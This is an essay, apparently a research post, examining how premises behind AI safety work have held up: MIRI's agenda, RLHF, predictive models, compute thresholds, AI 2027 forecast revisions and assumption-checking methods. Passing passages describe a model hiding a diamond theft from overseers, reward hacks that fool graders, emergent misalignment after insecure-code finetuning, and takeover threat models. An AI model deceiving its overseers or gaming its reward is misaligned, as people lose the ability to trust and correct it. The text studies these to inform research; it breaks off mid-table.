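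MIRI had previewed this result as "a major breakthrough" in the same announcement in which it said it was moving about half its research time to a new agenda on machine learning. In 2017 it shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy work, and in 2018 it decided to keep most new results private by default. Soares reported in December 2020 that the 2017 push had largely failed, in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work.

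In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6. In January 2024 the new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main goal would now be to get governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Bourgon's reasons were that the leadership had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than expected.

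Only the first of these concerns the old premise. The second would have been a reason to do more policy work even if the theory had been going well. MIRI also thought its policy efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but chose them because every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. This is the comparison used in the leverage rule. One colleague dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was best at research and should produce technical work to support regulation. An outside critic thought the policy work would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from doing technical research.

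Later in 2024 the agent foundations researchers left MIRI to continue independently. Others work on similar questions, including the team that Alex Altair was recruiting for when he spoke to Ford. Logical induction is a theorem, so it is as true now as in 2016 and anyone can build on it. Outsiders can't use the private results from after 2018, which is a serious drawback if research should stay useful after its premises shift. MIRI's reason for secrecy was that some findings might help people build dangerous AI sooner.

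The premise may be due another look, because MIRI's researchers gave up on *people* finishing the theory in time, and AI has since proved several famous conjectures. But agent foundations mostly lacks the right definitions, and a system that can prove a stated conjecture cannot necessarily identify which conjectures are worth stating. Nesov's hope that AI will complete half-finished agendas depends on AI being able to identify them.

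### Christiano's bet on known methods

In November 2016 Paul Christiano published an essay called *Prosaic AI alignment*, which started from nearly the opposite premise. He supposed that people might build AGI with existing methods, mostly by training larger neural networks, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He argued that this was likely enough to plan for, that researchers could start experiments immediately because the methods already existed, and that AGI of this kind might come soon and leave little time to prepare.

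So far his premise has mostly held. The systems that now prove theorems and write most of the leading companies' code are neural networks, adjusted step by step to reduce their errors, as in 2016. Engineers have made important inventions since then, notably the 2017 transformer, the network design behind language models. But they found it by trying designs and measuring the results, without first needing a theory of intelligence. Google DeepMind now lists the continuation of current methods as an assumption of its safety plan.

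Nobody has built AGI, so the premise could still prove false. People who expect AGI to take a long time, such as Erdil, often think present methods lack something important. If they are right, those methods could stop short of AGI despite a decade of evidence that they keep improving.

The work that followed had large effects, whether or not the premise ultimately holds. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict their answers, and the robot then learned to make movements that this network scored highly. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify in code. The method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. OpenAI later applied it to language models.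 In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and it released ChatGPT that November.

The method trains a model to give answers that people approve of, and people can be fooled. In 2021 Christiano and two colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an AI that guards a diamond while people watch through a camera. If a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens, the AI may represent the theft somewhere in its network while the people see nothing wrong. Training it to satisfy them then rewards the answer "the diamond is safe". The problem of getting a model to report this kind of hidden information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*, and it still has no general solution. Partly for reasons like this, some researchers now assume that a model may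 be misaligned and design oversight that would still work if it were.

"Prosaic alignment" is therefore another label that covers two claims. The first is that AGI will come from known methods, and the second is that people can align it by extending those methods. Evidence for the first has accumulated, but it has little bearing on the second. Christiano doesn't treat the second as established. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano wants development to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

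### Language models as predictors

In February 2023, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors tried to describe in *Conditioning Predictive Models* how people could use powerful AI safely without eliciting its latent knowledge. They assumed that a language model is best understood as a predictor. Developers train it to guess what comes next in a huge collection of text, so it may have learned to predict what a camera pointed at the world's documents would record. A user then gets useful work out of it by conditioning, which means supplying the start of a document whose likely continuation is what they want.

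Hubinger and his co-authors thought a model trained to predict was less likely to develop hidden aims of its own than any other powerful system they knew of, because prediction is a simple goal. But they also saw a risk in asking such a model for a brilliant alignment paper dated 2040. To predict the paper well, the model must account for who would write it, and by then the author may be an AI. If that AI is misaligned, an accurate prediction of its paper is dangerous. Their main advice was to choose conditions that make a human author likely, and not to ask for work far beyond what people can do.

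The obvious objection in 2023 was that ChatGPT had also gone through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for being good instead of likely. The co-authors answered with a hypothesis that this training might only be another way of conditioning, and a piece of mathematics gave the hypothesis some support. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model strays from its original predictions. Let π₀(*x*) be the probability the original model gives to answer *x*, *r*(*x*) the reward for that answer and β the strength of the penalty. Tomasz Korbak and two colleagues pointed out in 2022 that the best possible policy is then

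π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*) / β).

This has the form of Bayes's rule, with the original prediction as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A fully trained model would be the original predictor conditioned on the answer being good.

How much of the old predictor remains depends on β. Suppose the original model gives one answer 99% of the time and another 1% of the time, and the rare answer earns a reward of 1 while the common one earns 0.

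| Penalty strength β | Probability of the rewarded answer after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% |
| no penalty | 100% |

Someone who knows what the original model would say can still predict the trained model's answers fairly well if the penalty is strong. If it is weak, the reward determines almost everything, even when the rewarded answer is a trick that fools the grader.

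Developers have moved down this table. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, they trained models at length on problems with answers a computer can check, and some left out the penalty altogether. Rewarding a model for passing software tests does not particularly push it to write what a human author would have written. Agents weaken the premise further because they work for hours, see the results of their own actions and are rewarded for changing something in the world, whereas a predictor of documents only produces text. Prediction looked safe because it was simple, and training of this kind lacks that simplicity.

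Part of the view has survived. Developers still begin with prediction, and later training seems to work partly by selecting among characters the model has learned from text. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the resulting model recommended violence or praised the enslavement of humanity in about a fifth of its answers. That is much less surprising if the training taught the model to play someone who would write such code than if it only taught the model to write bad code. In the dispute over scheming, Hubinger himself holds that the default assistant is a character with desires that matter, which is closer to this explanation than to the idea of a pure predictor.

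The paper's warnings have held up better than its plan. Today's strongest results don't come from conditioning a pure predictor, but models now learn from a web full of text by and about AI, so the question of whom they are imitating is more pressing than it was in 2023.

### Rules based on training compute

Regulators took a different regularity as their premise. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors fall smoothly as developers train it with more computation, or *compute*, counted in arithmetic operations. Nobody can measure a model's "dangerous capability" before the model exists, so a law can't easily refer to it, but a company knows in advance how much compute it will use. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that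 a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵.

Laws that set thresholds for training compute assumed that capability roughly follows it. That assumption is weaker when models can use more compute at the time of use, because a model can do better without further training if it thinks for longer or makes more attempts. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem on 5% of its attempts, and a computer can check the answers. With 60 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, even though the model's training compute is unchanged.

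An early example came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model on mathematics and programming. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion words and word fragments. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment, that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. Companies can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it abilities that its own training budget would not have produced.

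The forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relies heavily on training compute. But by August 2026 the group had written that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

Regulators have mostly kept the measure and amended it. European guidelines from July 2025 count the computation used to generate artificial training data as well as to train the model. The AI Act also lets the European Commission change the threshold, or designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, kept the 10²⁶ threshold but also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and it reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It also requires a state agency to recommend each year whether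 to change its definitions. Neither law counts the computation that customers use afterwards. The American order doesn't show how regulators adapt, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025 for other reasons.

These patches may be adequate for the thresholds' purpose. More careful defenders of the thresholds, such as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler in 2024, recommended using compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. Such a filter can be useful even if it misses some dangerous models. A law that treated every model below the threshold as safe would need the stronger premise, which has failed.

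Some proposals count chips instead of training runs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side declares all its compute and inspectors audit the data centres. This also covers the compute used to run models after training, but it requires far more intrusive inspection.

### The AI 2027 forecasts

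The AI Futures Project also has an unusually full public record of revising a premise about dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland told AXRP that this timing roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept 2027 because it was still his single most likely year and would have been "annoying to change".

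The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median year. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next two years, the most likely year is 2027 but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. In January 2026 several newspapers compared the old most likely year with a new median and reported a larger delay than had happened. Lifland corrected them in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which lists his and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI. AGI here means AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which reports only that the medians moved about a year and a half closer.

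| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Some of the reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland suspected that people in AI lean towards short timelines |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | Lifland had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | Probably GPT-4 and other fast progress (Lifland) |
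| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | Time spent with people who had shorter timelines (Lifland) |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | Early results from the group's own model (Lifland) |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The gap between passing benchmarks and doing real work (Kokotajlo) |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Corrections to the model (Lifland) |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario (Kokotajlo) |
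| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

The early figures are rough. Lifland inferred the 2070 figure from a 30% chance that Kokotajlo had given for 2040, and the November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return" for humanity, which could come before AGI. Still, both men publicly moved their forecasts earlier at some times and later at others. Kokotajlo's median reached 2027 in December 2022, when it was about four and a half years away, and in January 2026 it was nearly five years away. Over those three years, the expected date had moved later by slightly more than the time that had passed. Jonas could call that a warning sign, and he would have had a fair point until the spring of 2026.

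In 2021, Lifland discounted short timelines because people who hold them are more likely to go into AI safety. In mid-2024 he shortened his own median timeline by three years, at least partly because he was spending time with such people. They may have had good arguments, but he writes in his entry for that period that he has forgotten exactly why he updated, so nobody can now check whether the evidence justified the change.

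Outside criticism may have pushed Lifland's forecast later. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The group's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of it but credits titotal with finding a few mistakes. That July, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model as one reason.

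The AI Futures Project also found an unstated premise in its own AGI forecasts. In August 2026 it admitted that it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for the possibility that governments might slow development. Its supplementary material implied that they allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. Its forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they are not directly comparable with the older ones, and quoting a date without that condition misstates the forecast.

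From 2026 the updates increasingly concern an earlier milestone, the *Automated Coder*. This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Between the start of the year and April, Kokotajlo's median for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to November 2027 and Lifland's to January 2030. Lifland's 80% range then ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so his median alone conveys very little of his view.

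Meanwhile, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A note added in July raised this to about 75%.

### One report and a large revision

The latest revision, on 10 November 2026, was the most abrupt of the year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think that a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In August, even Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, gave the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before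 2029.

The forecasters' main new evidence was the METR report on Anthropic that Patel also cited. According to the summary in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a combined score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old pace, and 80% of that is 0.72, so the forecasters calculated that AI's contribution alone would raise progress to about 1.7 times the old pace, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

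Both inputs are uncertain. METR introduced the 80% with the words "We guess" and stressed its uncertainty. The 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and the same arithmetic then puts AI's contribution between 1.1 and 2.5. METR also concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but it removed the detailed evidence for this from the public version.

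Next, the forecasters kept only the simulation runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date for a superhuman researcher in these runs was February 2027. But even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by then. The model had been badly wrong, and the group says it does not know why. The February date therefore comes from rare runs that may match the 1.7 for the wrong reasons. The group's simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on those runs, mostly fall between July 2027 and mid-2028.

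This is the kind of layering the Senate committee described, but the forecasters show each layer, begin the argument with "if they're right" and ask for corrections. A reader can replace 1.7 with 1.3. The headline, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", is less careful than the text.

Not everyone who trusts METR's measurements accepts the forecast. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the report, interprets it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed the findings, then grew uncomfortable with the conclusions people were drawing from them. People with long timelines mostly doubt the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman ability at everything else, because it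 may require data from outside AI companies. METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence about that later step. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many people are now making updates they should have made months earlier.

Wiblin (2026) describes AI timelines shortening across the field in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then lengthening later that year until they were longer than before. A researcher who had changed projects each time would have finished very little. This is one reason for researchers to choose which timelines to act on by considering how much their work could matter under each, as well as the latest median forecast.

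### When other papers build on the forecast

Other researchers now use the AI Futures Project's numbers as inputs. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long a pause agreed by two rival countries could last before secret cheating became too tempting. Gan built a separate model of how AI advances from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, and set it to match figures from one of the group's worked examples. In that example, the advance takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% probability of catastrophe.

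In Gan's worked example, cooperation can hold until month 18.9 of the pause, and halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8. A careless reader could easily cite these figures as measurements because they have a decimal place, but Gan labels the inputs clearly. The input table describes the group's figures as "judgments in its worked example", used for illustration, and Gan states in the text that they are not estimates of catastrophe risk. A companion paper, Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, describes its results as "a conditional scenario built from risk judgments", and its abstract gives every headline result for both a 75% and a 25% probability of catastrophe.

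In Gan's model, each month of development is nearly five times as dangerous if the assumed probability is 75% rather than 25%, because the total hazard is −ln(0.25), or 1.39, in the first case and −ln(0.75), or 0.29, in the second. Some of Gan's conclusions do not depend on either figure, though. For example, a paused leader keeps its lead for longer than the original gap would suggest, because the follower has less and less to copy as it catches up.

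Gan also repeats the main results with an advance that takes 36 months instead of 18. This tests the speed of the advance, but not whether it happens. The model's scale of capability runs from the Automated Coder to the all-round expert, so it assumes the step that Tadepalli says people dispute. Because that premise is built into the scale, no label in the table of inputs covers it. Both papers have the same author, so they show that careful labelling is possible, but not that it is common.

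### New arguments for an old conclusion

The arguments for takeover risk have also changed. *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Tom Adamczewski, 2019) compares them. The fullest early case, in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), relied on a sudden jump in capability that would put one AI so far ahead that it could take control before people could correct its goals. By 2019 several prominent researchers no longer relied on the jump. Christiano, for example, expected fast but gradual progress, and argued that people might still lose control bit by bit as they handed more decisions to systems that pursued the wrong things. Others had shifted their concern from misalignment to misuse, war between great powers, or competition eroding what people value.

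Many people therefore still believed that reducing risk from AI should be a priority, even though the best-known argument for it had lost much of its support. Adamczewski noted that nobody had set out the newer arguments in nearly as much detail as Bostrom had set out his, and that it was often unclear which of them had persuaded a given person.

A sympathetic reader will see the newer arguments as independent support for the same conclusion, since true conclusions often outlast the first arguments for them. Galileo wrongly thought the tides proved that the Earth moves, and Wegener was wrong about what moves continents. The arguments also changed partly because different people were making them. Christiano had never relied on Bostrom's jump, so he wasn't retreating from it.

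The suspicious reading is that people had built careers and friendships on the conclusion, so they looked for other arguments to support it. In Lakatos's terms, the conclusion was the hard core and the arguments were the replaceable protective belt. On this reading, the new arguments should count for less, because these people would have found some argument whether or not the conclusion was true.

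On either reading, the conclusion can still hold after one argument for it fails, but its probability should usually fall. Suppose someone saw two independent routes to disaster, a sudden takeover and a gradual loss of control, and gave each a 20% chance. The total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. If the chance of the sudden route drops to 5%, the total should drop to 24%. Someone who still says 36% must now think the gradual route has about a 33% chance, and should be able to say what they learned about it. People seldom published separate estimates for each route, so nobody can run this check on the shift that Adamczewski described.

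A similar dispute began in 2023, when Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened an older argument for AI risk. GPT-4 could judge fairly well what people would want in everyday situations, and he read earlier writing from MIRI as predicting that this would be very hard to achieve. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that they had always expected a capable AI to *understand* human values and had doubted only that it would act on them. If they are right, their argument did not change, but some passages in the old essays fit both interpretations.

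The argument from sudden change has since partly come back. *AI 2027* warns of a misaligned AI researcher that quickly improves itself, a scenario nearer to Bostrom's than to the one Christiano described in 2019, and Christiano himself now expects very rapid progress very soon. The argument's proponents can now cite a measured acceleration at a particular company. Because further measurements can strengthen or weaken their argument, it is harder to dismiss as a rationalisation than one that merely replaces an earlier argument.

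An individual's estimate can also stay about the same while the reasons for it change. When a reader asked the *AI 2027* team in January 2026 how their probability of doom had changed, one member answered that since 2022 there had been mostly bad news about governance and, on average, good news about the technical problem. He now expected companies to build AGI more hastily than he had previously thought, but he also saw a decent chance of getting an honest AI that could do alignment research at roughly human level. He usually said that the two changes roughly cancelled out, though he did not track the number very closely.

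## How can researchers use a premise and still notice when it fails?

The *AI 2027* forecasters published their dates, so they can trace how those dates moved, but Lifland no longer remembers exactly why he shortened his timeline in mid-2024. Researchers who write down a premise and what would count against it don't have to rely on memory. Military planners and intelligence analysts have standard procedures for recording both. Psychologists have tested a simpler habit, explaining how things could turn out differently, which covers less than those procedures but has better evidence.

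### Assumption-Based Planning

Around 1990 the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead by extending current trends. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute, thought this gave the Army one believable future and little preparation for any other. They developed a method that starts from an existing plan, which Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) describe in *Assumption-Based Planning*. It has five steps:

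1. Find the important assumptions, meaning those that would force a significant change of plan if they were false.
2. Pick out the vulnerable ones, which some plausible event could overturn within the planning period.
3. Name signposts, events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Choose *shaping actions*, which try to control whether the assumption holds.
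5. Choose *hedging actions*, which prepare for its failure.

Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), gives the example of someone driving to a dinner date in an unreliable car. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and joining a breakdown service is a hedging action. For Mara, persuading companies to install her monitor would be shaping, and writing it to work on a different kind of model too would be hedging.

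The first step is difficult because people leave their most important assumptions unstated. RAND's researchers found 23 assumptions behind the Army's draft doctrine, eight of them implicit. In the sample of nine they published, they thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. One was that American long-range weapons would at least roughly match any enemy's.

To find out what might overturn the assumptions, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking after a 30-year sleep and guess the Army's new role. The experts could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and their questions showed which changes they thought possible and relevant. Mara could ask Jonas what he would want to know if he woke in 2030. If he asked whether AI agents still write their plans in English, she would have found an assumption her monitor depends on.

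A good signpost is hard to define. One of the Army's assumptions was that the United States would keep its leading role in maintaining global stability. The United Nations might take over that role, but intervening in one conflict, or even in three out of four, would not show that it had. Planners have to decide in advance how many such cases would be enough. They also have to consider whether someone, such as an enemy, could fake the signal.

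Dewar and colleagues illustrate a successful signpost with the oil company Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for North Sea gas. The project depended on gas prices staying high, but they might fall if Europe dropped an informal 35% limit on Soviet supplies. Shell's planners listed people who might lead a Soviet opening to the West, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also hedged by cutting the platform's costs and not buying oil fields at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

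Nobody can take every precaution at once, so Dewar and colleagues suggest asking whether there will be a warning before an assumption fails. The planner can wait if the warning will come early enough to act on, or if the action would work quickly enough after the failure. Otherwise the planner should consider acting now. If Mara would hear about a new kind of model three months before its release but would need six months to adapt her monitor, she should start adapting it before she hears anything.

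There is little evidence that the method works. Shell's story comes from Peter Schwartz, who had led its scenario planning, and companies rarely publicise the signposts that misled them. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works. Following one plan for years would not prove it either without a rival plan for comparison. They call the method a success because planners find it useful.

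Dewar's book adds a case from late 2000, when consultants pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economic boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised and agreed to consider a downturn. The market fell before the company had done so, so identifying the assumption did little to protect the company.

### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts have a shorter procedure, the key assumptions check. It is one of the *structured analytic techniques* that the CIA explains in *A Tradecraft Primer*. These techniques spread after the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons, in which analysts had based uncertain judgments on other uncertain judgments. According to an online summary, *Key Assumptions Check*, analysts write down their current conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold. They ask why each item must be true and whether it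 might have been true once but be less so now. They keep only the assumptions the conclusion needs and consider what information would undermine each one.

The summary's example is the 2002 hunt for a sniper around Washington, in which police were looking for a white man with military training who acted alone and drove a white van. A check would have separated these claims and shown that some did little to narrow the search, since the suburbs had more than 70,000 registered white vans. The sniper turned out to be a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet. But he was an army veteran, so the claim about military training was correct, though the summary rates it as merely possible. A check can show that an assumption is weak, but not that it is false. The example also relies on hindsight.

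Unlike the check, which examines a belief, RAND's method examines a plan and ends with actions for someone to take. A researcher who runs the check on a forecast of AGI still has to decide what to change if the forecast fails.

Hardly anyone has tested assumptions checks. In *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce reviewed 63 intelligence papers. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, and only one was built around an assumptions check. The reviewers thought that paper was good. They also thought that papers using the techniques generally considered more possible outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. But they did not measure whether the papers' judgments came true, and better analysts may simply be more likely to use the techniques.

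*Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that evaluated 12 techniques, found moderate to strong evidence for three, not including the assumptions check. One of the three was devil's advocacy, in which somebody argues against the group's view. However, Artner and colleagues cite studies in which this sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. Both findings may hold if the effect depends on whether the critic believes the objections. A colleague who is only playing the sceptic is easier to dismiss than Jonas, who does disagree.

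Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that the techniques spread because influential people endorsed them, and might make judgments worse. Analysts who hear constant warnings about overconfidence may become underconfident, which some studies suggest they already are. They may second-guess themselves endlessly, or trust a conclusion too much because it came from a procedure. Mandel and Tetlock also point out that the techniques leave many choices to the analyst, so two people can follow the same steps and reach different answers. These are mostly hypotheses about the techniques in general, and few come from tests of the assumptions check. But they undermine the common defence that an untested check must be better than nothing.

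### Explaining a different outcome

Researchers can check themselves for bias on their own by asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested this habit in controlled experiments. They gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. People in such experiments usually find more faults in the study they disagree with, and finish with stronger views than they started with. Asking participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible made no difference, but telling others to ask themselves the question about the opposite result at each step removed the bias.

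In a second experiment, people chose interview questions to learn about someone's personality. Materials that brought the opposite personality to mind made their questions less one-sided than an instruction to be fair did.

Mara could use the same test on the METR report about Anthropic. If the report had found that AI was *not* speeding up research, would she have complained that it covered only one company and relied on a guess for AI's share of the acceleration? If so, she should give those complaints the same weight now.

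In three experiments reported in 1995, Hirt and Markman asked participants to explain either one hypothetical outcome or two, then judge how likely the outcomes were. Explaining one outcome made it seem more likely, as in the earlier experiments on imagination. Explaining a second outcome reduced this bias only if that outcome was plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first. Hirt and Markman think that people who have explained two outcomes go on to consider others without being asked.

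To counter the effect of her daily work, Mara might therefore explain how AGI could take until 2040, or how it could arrive in 2029 in a form her monitor cannot read. Explaining how all AI companies might close next month would probably have no effect.

Listing too many alternatives can backfire. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker asked people to list either two or ten ways a nineteenth-century war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten struggled to think of them, and they thought the actual result had been more predictable than those asked for two did. Two or three good alternatives are probably enough.

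All these experiments were short, and most participants had little at stake. The experiments show that people can judge evidence more evenly for an hour, but nobody knows whether the effect would last through years of work on a premise. Still, the habit takes only a few minutes, so even a small benefit would justify it.

### Google DeepMind's four assumptions

Few AI companies have stated their premises as clearly as Google DeepMind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists four background assumptions and explains how each affects the choice of research.

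| Assumption | What follows for the research | Events since |
|---|---|---|
| No human ceiling: nothing fundamental keeps AI built with current methods at human level | People need help from AI to supervise AI | Supported in mathematics, where AI has proved conjectures that people could not |
| Timelines: powerful AI may plausibly arrive by 2030 | Prefer safeguards that fit current training methods and are quick to add | Unresolved, though Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years |
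| Acceleration: AI that does research may speed up its own development | AI may have to do more of the safety work | METR found faster progress at Anthropic and credited much of it to AI, but a runaway loop would be a much larger effect |
| Continuity: general capability will not jump unless inputs such as computing power and research effort do | Test safeguards as capabilities grow, and plan only for the next several increases in scale | Consistent with events so far, but hard to test |

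Events so far have fit the assumptions on this list, but the first three are so cautious that they could hardly have failed. For example, if AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, it will still have been plausible in 2025 that it would. The second assumption would have been easier to judge if it had included a probability.

Continuity is a bolder premise. It sets no limit on how fast AI improves from one year to the next, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute it. METR concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. This does not necessarily contradict continuity, because research effort is also an input, and the AIs' own research presumably counts. Unless someone says beforehand how large a jump would count against continuity, a defender can explain almost any improvement by pointing to an input that also grew.

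Continuity is also the assumption the others depend on most, because Shah and colleagues plan to find flawed assumptions by testing their approach as capabilities improve. That works only if the flaws appear gradually. After a sudden jump there might be no warning and no time to react, so preparing now would then be the better choice under RAND's two questions. DeepMind has a partial hedge in its second line of defence, which includes monitoring and restricted access and is meant to limit the harm even if training has produced a misaligned model.

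The list gives implications for its assumptions, but no signposts, review dates or instructions for what to do if an assumption fails. DeepMind handles dangerous capabilities more concretely, by defining thresholds, testing models against them and preparing safeguards based on when it expects a model to cross one. It could treat its background assumptions similarly. For example, it could commit to reviewing its continuity assumption if a new model beat its predecessor by more than a stated margin across many unrelated tests.

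The paper's scope also needs a signpost. Shah and colleagues cover AI that matches roughly the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leave the new risks of superintelligence for later. That was reasonable in 2025, but if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, the postponed work could be needed within a year or two.

### Being ready at any time

In computing, an *anytime* algorithm gives a usable answer whenever somebody stops it, and a better answer the longer it runs. Shah and colleagues use the word for safety measures that a company could put in place quickly if it had to. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also include "anytime preparedness" in their research plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, but they are trying to build something quite different.

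Bengio and colleagues propose a *Scientist AI*, which would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. They would like it to replace AI agents in much scientific work. Their work would keep some of its value even if companies build powerful agents, because the same system could act as a guardrail that estimates how likely each action an agent proposes is to cause harm and blocks the risky ones.

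DeepMind's approach is safer if very capable AI arrives early, because it adds to systems that already exist. Bengio and colleagues rely on an extra premise, that a very capable AI can be built without goals and will stay that way. If they are right, their method could keep working at levels of capability that DeepMind has put off addressing. But it would be little help as a guardrail if it were ready a year after the agents it was meant to check.

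An invented example shows when a project that is useful before it is finished is the better choice. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of any of the next ten years. One project is worth nothing until it finishes at the end of year six, when it is worth 100 units. Another gains 12 units of usable value each year until it reaches 72. The first has an even chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 50. The second has an expected value of 54, even though its finished product is worth 28% less.

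### How much salvage value is enough?

Researchers can also protect themselves by choosing work with enough salvage value. Take the earlier choice between a programme that yields 100 units only if P is true and an alternative that always yields 30, and suppose that the programme now also yields 30 if P is false. If *p* is the probability of P, its expected yield is

100 × *p* + 30 × (1 − *p*) = 30 + 70 × *p*.

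This is never below 30. The programme matches the safe alternative when P is false and beats it when P is true, so a researcher can choose it without knowing anything about *p*. Smaller salvage values also help.

| Yield if P is false | The programme is better if P is likelier than | Value of learning for certain whether P is true, if *p* is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 18 |
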